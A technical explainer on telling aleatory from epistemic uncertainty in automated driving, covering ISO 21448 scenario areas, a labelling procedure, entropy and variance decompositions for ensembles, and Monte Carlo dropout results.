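# Distinguishing aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in self-driving perception and planning

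## Self-driving systems and the kinds of uncertainty they face

A self-driving system, which engineers usually call an automated driving system, is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives a road vehicle for some or all of a trip. The industry grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road. At level 3, the system also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system must reach a safe state by itself when it cannot continue, and a level 5 system can drive anywhere.

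A self-driving system always acts on incomplete information, and engineers commonly classify the resulting uncertainty by its source. Aleatory uncertainty (often written "aleatoric" in machine-learning papers) comes from variation that a given model treats as random and that more data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data, better inputs or a better model could reduce. Some authors add unknown unknowns, which are relevant objects, conditions or interactions that the model leaves out and its developers have not thought of. Classifying uncertainty this way should help developers decide whether to learn more or to accept the variation and design for it.

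### From sensors to steering

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". Prediction software estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and control software turns these choices into steering and braking commands.

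An error early in this chain affects everything after it. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead, and brakes. The planning software responded correctly to a vehicle that did not exist. The standard also points out that a vehicle only ever has a partial and possibly wrong projection of the real scene. It therefore matters what perception passes on along with its list of objects, because if the output is just "pedestrian, one metre from the kerb", the planner gets the same input from a clear view as from a guess.

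Every system below level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. The domain can be narrow. BMW's first level 3 system, described in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), drives only in motorway traffic jams at no more than 60 km/h. A narrow domain avoids some uncertainty, since a car that stays on the motorway seldom meets a pedestrian at a kerb. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a paper from the car supplier Bosch, call this uncertainty prevention. When the system cannot continue safely, it needs to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place.

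### One figure at the kerb

A self-driving car approaches a parked van at dusk. Its camera detects what looks like a shoulder and part of a leg beside the van, at the kerb.

Some of the uncertainty here is aleatory. Random sensor noise makes the measured position of the shoulder jump by a few centimetres from frame to frame. The person, if it is a person, may step out or wait. A record of ten thousand people beside parked vans would show the developers what share of them step out, but not what this one will do. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, an introduction from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, classes human behaviour as aleatory and traces the word to *alea*, Latin for dice. Gansch and Adee add that aleatory uncertainty is irreducible only for a given choice of model, so a model with more inputs might predict part of what looked random.

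The perception network adds epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that nearly all the pedestrians in its training images stood in full view and in daylight, and the car now approaches a half-hidden person at the kerb at dusk. The network outputs a probability of 0.6 for "pedestrian", while a second network of the same design, trained from different random starting values, outputs 0.2 for the same person. The outputs differ because the training images contain too few half-hidden figures at dusk, and a few thousand more would probably narrow the gap. Werling and colleagues give a simpler example. Just after start-up, a car has only a rough estimate of its wheel diameters, which it needs for measuring speed, and the estimate improves with every measurement.

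Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can produce the same odds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give fifty-fifty odds for both. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

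Now suppose that the "shoulder" is the lid of a delivery robot. The network has no class for delivery robots, because nobody on the team had thought of them. It will still spread its probabilities over "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "post", since it has no other outputs. This is an unknown unknown, which Gansch and Adee call ontological uncertainty. They illustrate it with a universe that seems to hold only two planets. An observer can tabulate where the planets tend to be and improve the table with more observations, until the planets move in a way that no table predicted, because there is a third planet. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is, while ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is correct at all and shows itself through surprise. They concede that the boundary is blurred. It also moves, because once somebody on the team identifies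 delivery robots as a missing class, the gap becomes ordinary epistemic uncertainty.

### Putting numbers on it

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. For the figure at the kerb a network might output 0.7 for "pedestrian", 0.2 for "cyclist" and 0.1 for "post". (All numbers about this figure are invented illustrations.)

Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits. If the person is as likely to step out as to wait, the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0.47 bits when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and to zero when the outcome is certain. The fair coin and the Swahili word both have an entropy of 1 bit, so the entropy of a single distribution cannot distinguish randomness from ignorance. Telling them apart requires comparing the distributions of several models.

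An example from Werling and colleagues, with numbers chosen for clarity rather than realism, illustrates the posterior distribution and the predictive probability. A sensor meets 1,000 representative pedestrians and misses none of them. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because the result may have been luck. The posterior distribution describes how probable each possible miss rate is after the test. If all miss rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, there is still a 37% probability that the true rate is above 1 in 1,000, and a probability below 1% that it is above 1 in 200. The predictive probability averages over these possible rates to give the probability of a miss at the next encounter, here 1/1002. After $k$ misses in $n$ encounters, it is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, so a sensor with two misses in the same test gets 3/1002.

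Werling and colleagues treat each individual miss as aleatory and the unknown miss rate as epistemic. The predictive probability combines the two, so it doesn't show how well developers know the miss rate. A sensor with 1,000 misses in a million encounters has a predictive probability of about 1 in 1,000, but so can a sensor tested on far fewer encounters. Both have the same predicted chance of missing the next pedestrian, but further testing is more useful for the less-tested sensor, because another 1,000 encounters could change its estimated miss rate substantially and would barely change the other's.

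Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a network assigns a probability of 0.7 for "pedestrian" to each of 1,000 figures, about 700 should turn out to be pedestrians. If only 550 do, the network is overconfident. Calibration cannot be checked on a single case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that wrongly labels a photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty, but a perfectly calibrated classifier would also be wrong about 17 times in 100 at that level of certainty.

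### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 26262, for electrical and electronic parts that malfunction. It is based on the assumption that a vehicle is safe if it works as specified. Perception does not fit that assumption well. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement that the system detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. No current perception system can meet this requirement every time, even when every component works.

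ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), attributes hazards of this sort to functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, or a limit on performance, such as the range of a sensor. Insufficiencies can occur in the planner as well as in perception, and *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) examines a trajectory planner for them. An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it. For the figure at the kerb, the triggering condition might be dusk and the parked van together.

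ISO sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The cases in the table are illustrative examples.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: a half-hidden figure at dusk, which the developers know the system detects late | Area 1: an adult in full view at a lit crossing |
| **Unknown** | Area 3: a wet road, low sun and a reflective costume, a combination that nobody has considered and in which perception fails | Area 4: a person with a surfboard, whom nobody foresaw and for whom the car stops anyway |

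*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the goal as evaluating and reducing the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Testing on real roads reveals unknown scenarios, which moves them from Area 3 to Area 2. A better sensor or a narrower design domain can then move them to Area 1. Following the standard, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that developers can evaluate known scenarios directly but must rely on statistics for unknown ones. The recommended methods include exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the system after release. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their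 risk, so one frequent and severe scenario in Area 2 can matter more than many rare ones in Area 3.

Area 2 does not correspond exactly to aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, nor Area 3 to unknown unknowns. The developers may know all about dusk, vans and dark coats but never have considered the three together. The scenario then falls in Area 3, even though their models include each element. An unknown unknown can also be harmless, which puts it in Area 4.

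Werling and colleagues also complain that, for level 3 and above, the standard suggests dividing a risk target for the whole vehicle into targets for its components but is vague about how to do it. The standard is being revised, and the Serbian standards body ISS dates the start of work on a new working draft to 3 July 2026.

### Unknown to whom?

Readers of ISO 21448 usually take "unknown" to mean unknown to the engineers. Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the vehicle and each network inside it need their own analysis. Applied to a machine, "known" is a loose term for what information the software has and whether it uses that information.

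A pedestrian in a reflective costume is unknown to engineers who have never come across one. Engineers can also overlook things they do know. For example, they may know that pedestrians differ in race but assume, without checking, that the detector works for everybody.

Anything a network fails to identify is unknown to it. The cause may be a type of clothing absent from its training images, or something less obvious, as when the network detects a pedestrian in one frame but misses the same pedestrian in the next.

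The information that reaches the vehicle's planner depends heavily on how the software combines data from its sensors. If the lidar detects the figure at the kerb but the camera network misses it, and the software gives priority to the camera, the planner never receives the lidar's detection.

These viewpoints overlap only partly. A network for traffic signs cannot detect pedestrians, but the same vehicle may carry another network that can. A network may also generalise correctly to an object that no engineer foresaw, although Madala and Do are a little inconsistent on this, since they also write that whatever engineers have never heard of stays unknown to the vehicle and its networks. They offer a running example and no experiment, which seems enough because each kind of unknown has its own remedy. For example, more training images would help with the unfamiliar clothing but not with a lidar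 detection that the software discards.

### Where the terms come from

The words "aleatory" and "epistemic" first distinguished probability as the stable frequency of an event from probability as a degree of belief. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces this use to Ian Hacking's 1975 work on the period between Pascal and Laplace. Later authors applied the terms to uncertainty in models, and the usual references are Hora (1996) and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009). Senge and colleagues brought the distinction into machine learning in 2014, applying it to medical decisions. Kendall and Gal followed in 2017 with a paper on deep learning for computer vision, which is now in the bibliography of ISO 21448.

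The meaning of epistemic uncertainty narrowed as the term moved into deep learning. For Hora, the missing knowledge could be expert judgement, further variables or the right type of model. Deep-learning researchers often assume that a large network can represent the truth, so that only its parameters are uncertain and more training data will determine them. Gruber and colleagues reject this assumption because it requires every relevant feature to be available and measured without error. The figure beside the van is a fair counterexample, since more images from the same angle will not reveal what the van hides.

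People who build these systems disagree about how much the distinction matters. Werling and colleagues, whose framework BMW used to develop and release its level 3 system, find it helpful for understanding a system but "not crucial", since probability theory combines both kinds in a single estimate of risk. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree in part: if an agent has to decide at once, the source of its uncertainty may be irrelevant. But often the agent can delay the decision or find out more first. The car approaching the van can do either. Braking early helps whatever the source of the uncertainty, while moving half a metre to the left helps only if a better view would reduce the uncertainty.

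## Deciding whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic

Structural reliability engineers define the distinction in two ways, which can give the same uncertainty different labels. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, instead treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure, for example the random variation in its materials and loads. They treat epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the person who analyses the structure.

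The definitions often agree. Li and colleagues give the example of wind pressing on a building. The wind varies randomly, and engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past records, so their estimates are uncertain but improve as the records grow. Under either definition, uncertainty about the next gust is aleatory and uncertainty about the statistics is epistemic.

The definitions give different answers when somebody finds a way to predict part of what looked random. Suppose a camera that tracks head movements lets a car predict half of the pedestrians who step off the kerb. Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, part of the uncertainty became epistemic when the developers saw that they could reduce it this way. If aleatory uncertainty is instead a property of the pedestrians, that part was always epistemic and the developers had mislabelled it. This second definition is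 hard to apply because nobody can rule out that a future sensor will predict more.

### Two planets and two models

Gansch and Adee's universe of two planets is a good test because nothing in it is hidden. Newton's laws give a deterministic model, with which an observer can calculate every later position from the planets' starting positions and velocities. The observer's table of past positions is a second model, which gives only the chance of finding a planet in each region of space. Gansch and Adee accept both models, the deterministic one as useful for calculating a satellite's trajectory and the probabilistic one for predicting the chance of a meteor impact.

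Uncertainty about a planet's position at a given moment is aleatory in the probabilistic model, while the deterministic model has no randomness. The planets are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the model. Each model also has its own epistemic uncertainty. The probabilistic model's table may contain errors, which more observations would correct. The deterministic model's equations treat each planet as a point, so they are inaccurate if the planet's mass is uneven, and correcting them would require knowing how that mass is distributed.

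Gansch and Adee make an exception for quantum processes, which they regard as inherently random. Some camera noise at dusk comes from such a process, the random arrival of photons at the sensor. For practical purposes, pedestrians, tyres and lane markings are not inherently random.

The view that aleatory uncertainty is a property of the thing studied is partly right, because once developers have chosen the inputs, the variation that remains is a fact about the world that they can measure. Gruber and colleagues use this idea to define aleatory uncertainty as $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)$, the variance of the outcome $Y$ in the true relationship between $Y$ and the inputs $x$, and they count everything else as epistemic. For a fair die with no measurements, all the uncertainty is aleatory, but none would be if somebody could measure every relevant physical quantity as the die left the hand.

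### What a new sensor changes

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of modeling how far different cars travel on a highway in a fixed time without knowing their speeds. The distances look random, and recording more cars does not make them more predictable. Once the data include speed, a model can learn how distance depends on it, and any uncertainty that remains because the model has too few examples is epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about physics, where a richer model can reveal structure in apparent noise.

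Adding an input to a perception network can reduce aleatory uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty. At dusk, a rubbish bag and a person in a dark coat can look alike to an ordinary camera, however many images the developers collect. A thermal camera would tell most of them apart because the person is warm, but the network would then have more inputs and, at first, few thermal images to learn from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect this tradeoff in general, because a more complicated model needs more data.

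Even the reduction in aleatory uncertainty from adding information holds only on average. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, gives the example of a property whose predicted probability of sale moves closer to one half when the model's input includes the fact that it is a Park Avenue penthouse. Similarly, suppose that 10% of people at the kerb step out, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Suppose also that one in ten people at the kerb is at a bus stop, and that half of those step out. Adding bus stops as an input lowers the average entropy to 0.38 bits but raises it to 1 bit for a person at a bus stop.

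New information can also change whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic without changing its amount. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two independent random bits and a sensor that reports whether they match. Similarly, suppose the lane at some roadworks is equally likely to shift left or right, whichever way it shifted at the previous roadworks. A car that cannot yet see the lane, and did not drive through the previous roadworks, receives a message that the lane shifts the same way at both. The odds are still fifty-fifty, but looking up the previous roadworks would now reveal which way the lane shifts. It would have revealed nothing before the message, so the whole bit of uncertainty has changed from aleatory to epistemic.

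### Errors from a model that is too simple

A model can make errors because it has the wrong form, even when its inputs are right. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, 40 metres from 20 and 90 metres from 30. The best straight line through these three points misses them by 3 to 7 metres, and a thousand more measurements at the same speeds would not improve the fit. A formula that uses the square of the speed fits all three points exactly.

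Researchers disagree about whether to call the misses aleatory or epistemic. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, some researchers call them aleatory because no amount of data will reduce them within the chosen class of models. Others call them epistemic and reserve "aleatory" for what no model could predict from the available inputs. Gruber and colleagues' definition also makes them epistemic. Calling them epistemic seems better for a car maker, since otherwise the safety case would treat an error that somebody could correct with a better formula as unavoidable variation.

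### When the label changes the answer

When the label "aleatory" or "epistemic" depends on the model, the choice of model can affect a decision even if the average estimate stays about the same. This problem came up early in earthquake engineering. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review panel's chapter published by National Academies Press, compares two models of a site in the eastern United States. One treats earthquakes as random events spread evenly over an area. The other contains individual faults, whose number, position and stress are uncertain. The average estimate of the hazard is about the same in both, because little is known about the faults in either case. But the detailed model has far more epistemic uncertainty, so a decision based on the 95th percentile of the estimates, for example, would depend on which model the analysts chose.

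The panel also considers a bet on a coin toss. The uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic afterward, while the coin is still covered, but a rational person should accept the same odds at both times.

Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, tested the effect of relabelling numerically. They simulated a slowly cracking weld in a nuclear reactor's pipework and calculated the pressure at which it would burst after 60 years. They ran seven versions, keeping each input's probability distribution the same and changing only which inputs they labelled epistemic. In each version, an outer loop drew 3,000 sets of values for the epistemic inputs. For each set, an inner loop drew 3,000 sets of values for the aleatory inputs, which gave nine million burst pressures per version.

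When they pooled all the burst pressures, the versions gave almost identical results. They then averaged the burst pressures within each inner loop and calculated a cautious value, the average that they could be 95% sure of exceeding. This value varied by more than 30 megapascals between labellings, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5. The label on one input, the stress left over from welding, made the largest difference. Averaging over the inner loop smooths out the variation in an aleatory input, but an epistemic input moves the whole average up or down.

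A release rule for a self-driving car could have the same weakness. Suppose the rule requires 95% confidence that the average miss rate is below some limit. The developers could relabel a poorly known input as aleatory, which would narrow the spread of the averages and could let them meet the limit without new evidence. Relabelling would not help them if the rule used only the predictive probability.

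### A procedure for choosing the label

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition is more practical, but it lets a team call an uncertainty aleatory merely because nobody has thought hard about it. Developers can guard against this by writing down their answers to four questions.

1. Which quantity is uncertain, and in which model?
2. What evidence would narrow the uncertainty?
3. Can that evidence arrive before the decision, before release or never?
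4. Does the same ignorance affect many vehicles at once?

"More data" is too vague an answer when developers ask what evidence would help. Young proves this with a small example. All the training data come from one place, where the outcomes are coin tosses. At a second place, the outcome depends entirely on a hidden fact, and the coin tosses carry no information about it. No amount of data from the first place reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation at the second place removes it. By the standard measure, all of this uncertainty is epistemic, although epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the kind that more training data should reduce.

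Developers could face this problem with a new type of matt black road barrier that their lidar may not detect. If the fleet drives only in a city without such barriers, another ten million kilometres there will not help, but an afternoon testing with one on a track might. Young also shows that the change is gradual. If a small share of the training data comes from the right place, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that share. If the barrier appears in one recorded scene in a million, 100,000 more scenes will probably not contain it.

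Timing matters because a car has much less time than its developers to reduce an uncertainty. Checking the kerb again takes half a second, while collecting and labelling a new set of images can take months. Developers can reduce the uncertainty about how an unfamiliar vehicle will move in the next version of the software. The planner may have only two seconds, so it has to allow for a wide range of possible movements, much as it would if the vehicle moved at random.

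Evidence that arrives after a car's release can matter to decisions made before release. The National Academies Press chapter gives the example of a building owner whose estimated earthquake hazard might later rise above a legal limit. Strengthening a finished building is expensive, while an equally large fall in the estimate would save the owner little. The owner should therefore consider how much the estimate might still change before building. A car maker is in a similar position if road data could push an estimated miss rate above a limit and force a recall.

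The question about many vehicles is there because shared ignorance can make failures occur together, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn.

The table applies the procedure to a car with cameras, lidar and a map. The entries are illustrative judgements and could differ for a car with other equipment.

| Uncertain quantity | Evidence that would narrow it | When it can arrive | Shared by many vehicles? | Label |
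|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a pedestrian stands behind a parked van | A view from another angle | Before the decision, if the car can slow down or move over | No, since each van hides a different space | Epistemic |
| Whether a visible pedestrian will step out within two seconds, given position and speed | Head direction and gait, for part of it | Before the decision for that part, never for the rest | Not one person's choice, but a wrong estimate of how many people step out is shared | Mostly aleatory |
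| The error in the next lidar reading in steady rain | None | Never | Not the individual error, but a noise model based on dry weather is shared | Aleatory |
| The position of a lane boundary where the markings have worn away | A detailed map, or the paths of vehicles ahead | Before release for the map, before the decision for the paths | Yes, among vehicles with the same map or network | Epistemic |
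| Tyre friction on the next 100 metres | Gentle braking, or reports from vehicles ahead | Partly before the decision | Yes, when frost covers a region | Epistemic |
| How an unfamiliar type of vehicle will move | Recordings of such vehicles | Before release, if somebody has thought of them | Yes, among vehicles with the same software | Epistemic, or an unknown unknown if nobody has thought of them |

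Several of these labels depend on which quantity is uncertain. The error in a single lidar reading is unpredictable, but the car can estimate the distance to a stationary object more accurately by averaging several readings. If single readings are typically off by 10 centimetres (an invented figure) and their errors are independent, the average of 25 readings will typically be off by only 2 centimetres. The car can collect those readings before it has to act, so its uncertainty about the distance is partly epistemic.

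Whether uncertainty about road friction is aleatory or epistemic depends on the model. Before release, developers might simulate a million journeys and draw the friction at random for each one, which makes the uncertainty aleatory in the simulation. When a car approaches a particular icy bridge, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the friction there has a definite value that the car has not yet measured.

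The pedestrian's intention is the hardest case in the table to classify. Fraunhofer's aleatory label for human behaviour suits a planner that receives only positions and speeds. Some of the variation would become predictable if perception also passed on where the person was looking. Nobody knows how much, so the developers will have to test it with that information added.

### Rarer or more predictable?

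Werling and colleagues call the unpredictable appearance of a pedestrian in the lane aleatory because collecting more data will not make it less likely, and they say the same about brake failure. This is a poor reason for the label. Measuring a wheel does not change its diameter either, yet they treat uncertainty about the diameter as epistemic because measurements improve the estimate. The comparable question for the pedestrian is whether data could improve predictions of where and when one will appear.

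In an invented example, a car drives along 10,000 stretches of motorway and meets a pedestrian in its lane on ten of them. A broken-down vehicle is on the hard shoulder of 100 stretches, and eight of the ten pedestrians appear there. A model that ignores breakdowns assigns every stretch a 1 in 1,000 probability of a pedestrian. A model that includes them assigns 8 in 100 beside a breakdown and about 1 in 5,000 elsewhere. Pedestrians are equally common in both cases, but the second model gives the car good reason to slow down on the 100 stretches with a breakdown and little reason to on the rest.

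By contrast, a fence that kept half of the pedestrians off the road everywhere would reduce the number the car meets from ten to five, but it wouldn't help the developers predict where the car would meet them.

The label may still be right for BMW's purpose. Werling and colleagues write only that such events "can be seen as" random. Their system drives in motorway traffic jams, and a risk calculation for it might need only the average number of pedestrians per hour. In a model with only that rate, the uncertainty about when a pedestrian will appear is aleatory, and the uncertainty about the rate is epistemic. Data from more driving would improve the estimate of the rate but wouldn't make each pedestrian's appearance easier to predict.

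The argument is weaker still for brakes, because data can make a brake failure less likely if somebody acts on it. A sensor that measures the thickness of the brake pads can predict some failures, and a workshop that replaces the pads in time will prevent them.

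## Estimating both kinds in a perception network

A moving car needs estimates of both kinds of uncertainty for every object it detects, several times a second. An ordinary perception network takes a camera image or a lidar point cloud (a set of measured points in three dimensions) and outputs a probability for each class. These probabilities represent aleatory uncertainty at best, because training sets the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to one set of values. Other values would fit the training data about as well and might classify the figure at the kerb differently, but a single network contains no information about them.

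The posterior distribution over a network's weights captures epistemic uncertainty because it gives the probability of each set of weights after training. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it or use a substitute. The easiest approximation to understand is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The car's software runs every member on the same image and averages their outputs to get the predictive probability. It then compares the uncertainty of that average with the uncertainty of each member's own output.

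### Splitting the uncertainty about class

The usual measure for classes is entropy. If $p_m$ is the class distribution from member $m$ of an ensemble with $M$ members, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m .$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' entropies estimates the aleatory part. The remainder, the mutual information $I$, estimates the epistemic part. It is the average number of bits of information we would gain about which member to believe by learning the object's true class, and it is zero when all members output the same distribution.

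The table applies the formula to three invented cases with four members each. The values are in bits.

| Outputs of the four members | Total | Aleatory | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 0.5 for "pedestrian" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two give 0.99 for "pedestrian" and two give 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All four give 0.99 for "car", but the object is not a car | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When all four members give 0.5, the average is also 0.5. The training images may have contained many dim figures like this one, half of them pedestrians, in which case more images of the same kind would not help.

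When two members give 0.99 and two give 0.01, each prediction is nearly certain, but half of them must be wrong. The average is again 0.5, so the total uncertainty is the same as in the first case, but nearly all of it is now epistemic.

A confident answer of "car" is the dangerous case. Suppose the object is a horse-drawn carriage, and no training image contained one. All four members learned from the same images that a large body on wheels is a car, so they agree, and the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero. Disagreement measures how much the training data and the network's design allow the members' answers to differ, not whether those answers are correct.

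Even a large disagreement between networks can account for little of the total uncertainty. The two networks that gave 0.6 and 0.2 for the figure beside the van have a total uncertainty of 0.97 bits, but only 0.12 bits of it is epistemic because each network's own prediction was highly uncertain.

Mutual information also has several odd properties that Wimmer and colleagues identified in 2023, as Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) note in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. It changes when every member's probability shifts by the same amount. For example, it is 0.03 bits for two members that output 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.06 bits for two that output 0.75 and 0.95. It is also only 0.28 bits under complete ignorance, when the members' probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, but reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members output 0 and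 half output 1.

Grünefeld and colleagues prefer to split the variance for each class:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2 .$$

The last term is the epistemic part, and it is 0.01 for both pairs of members above. They write that this split avoids the problems with mutual information, but it seems to share the problem about ignorance, since an even spread gives 0.08 and a division between 0 and 1 gives 0.25. The two splits agree on which part dominates in all three cases in the table. The choice of split matters more when developers set a threshold, because the same gap between members is more likely to exceed a limit on mutual information near 0 or 1 than near one half.

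### Splitting the uncertainty about position and size

A network can describe a distance, or one side of a box, with a mean and a variance. If member $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The average predicted variance is the aleatory part, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part. Suppose four members estimate the distance to the figure at the kerb, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres (again, invented numbers). If their means are 19.8, 20.0, 20.0 and 20.2 metres, the aleatory variance is 0.09 and the epistemic variance is 0.02, which gives a total standard deviation of 0.33 metres. If the means are 18, 18, 22 and 22 metres, the epistemic variance is 4 and the total standard deviation is about 2 metres. Any one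 member alone would output a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in both cases.

Nobody can label a training image with the correct variance. The network learns it from its own errors, through the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, derive this loss for one measurement:

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2 .$$

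Suppose the network's estimate is 2 metres off. The loss is 2.0 if the predicted standard deviation is 1 metre, 1.2 if it is 2 metres, and 1.5 if it is 4 metres. The fraction penalises the network for errors that are large relative to its predicted variance, and the logarithm penalises it for predicting a large variance everywhere. The loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the typical error for that kind of input. Wrong labels also do less harm, because the network can predict a high variance where its errors are large, which gives those examples less weight in training.

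Learned variance adds almost nothing to the running time, because it needs only a few more outputs. *Difficulty-Aware Label-Guided Denoising for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) cites two methods that use it. Gaussian YOLOv3, a detector, uses the predicted variance of each box to correct its confidence and reduce false detections. MonoFlex estimates depth in several ways from one image and gives more weight to the less uncertain estimates.

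The method assumes that errors follow a particular distribution, usually a Gaussian. It also assumes that errors on the road resemble errors in training. A network that has almost memorised its training images makes small errors on them, so it learns variances that are too small for new images. For an unfamiliar object, the network has no relevant training data for predicting the variance either.

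### Monte Carlo dropout and the results of 2017

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which makes the network less likely to memorise its data. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training. The software runs the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time, and treats the outputs as if they came from the members of an ensemble. Each run amounts to a draw from a simple distribution that approximates the posterior. The epistemic estimate comes from how much the outputs differ, which depends partly on the share of units that the developers choose to switch off.

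The repeated runs are slow. Kendall and Gal's network needed 150 milliseconds for one image on a graphics card of the period, and 50 runs often took 50 times as long. In those 7.5 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 100 metres. Newer hardware is much faster, but the ratio stays the same unless the runs can happen in parallel or only the last few layers use dropout, which lets the software compute the earlier layers just once.

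Kendall and Gal combined dropout with learned variance and tested whether the two estimates behaved as epistemic and aleatory uncertainty should. They trained a depth-estimation network on all, half or a quarter of 400 Make3D photographs with depths from a laser scanner, then tested it on other Make3D photographs and on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes.

| Training data | Test data | Aleatory variance | Epistemic variance |
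|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.51 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.52 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.49 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.39 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.46 | 4.87 |

Training on four times as much data cut the epistemic variance on Make3D by almost two thirds and barely changed the aleatory variance. On indoor scenes, only the epistemic variance increased. Kendall and Gal concluded that safety-critical systems need an epistemic estimate to recognise situations absent from their training data.

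Their results for classification are less clear-cut. They trained a second network to label every pixel of a street scene, using 367 images from the CamVid dataset. With four times as much training data, its epistemic measure fell by only about 30%. On indoor scenes, the epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but the aleatory entropy also more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26, although they state that aleatory uncertainty does not increase for unfamiliar inputs. They also found that a model with only the aleatory estimate and a model with only the epistemic estimate ranked pixels similarly, an early sign that the two estimates can rise and fall together.

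### Ensembles and their cheaper relatives

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks. Developers usually train them on the same data from different random starting values, so they end up with different weights. The members should agree where the training data determine the answer, and they can differ elsewhere. This assumes that random starting values produce enough variety, but members of the same design can make the same mistake, as with the carriage.

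An ensemble of five takes about five times as much training, memory and computation as one network. In *GroupEnsemble*, a paper from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) consider this too much for a system that has to react in real time. Their alternative applies to detectors based on DETR, in which an encoder extracts features from the image and a decoder searches them with a few hundred learned vectors called object queries. Each query outputs one possible object. GroupEnsemble runs several groups of queries through the decoder at once and prevents the groups from exchanging information, so each group produces a complete set of detections in a single pass.

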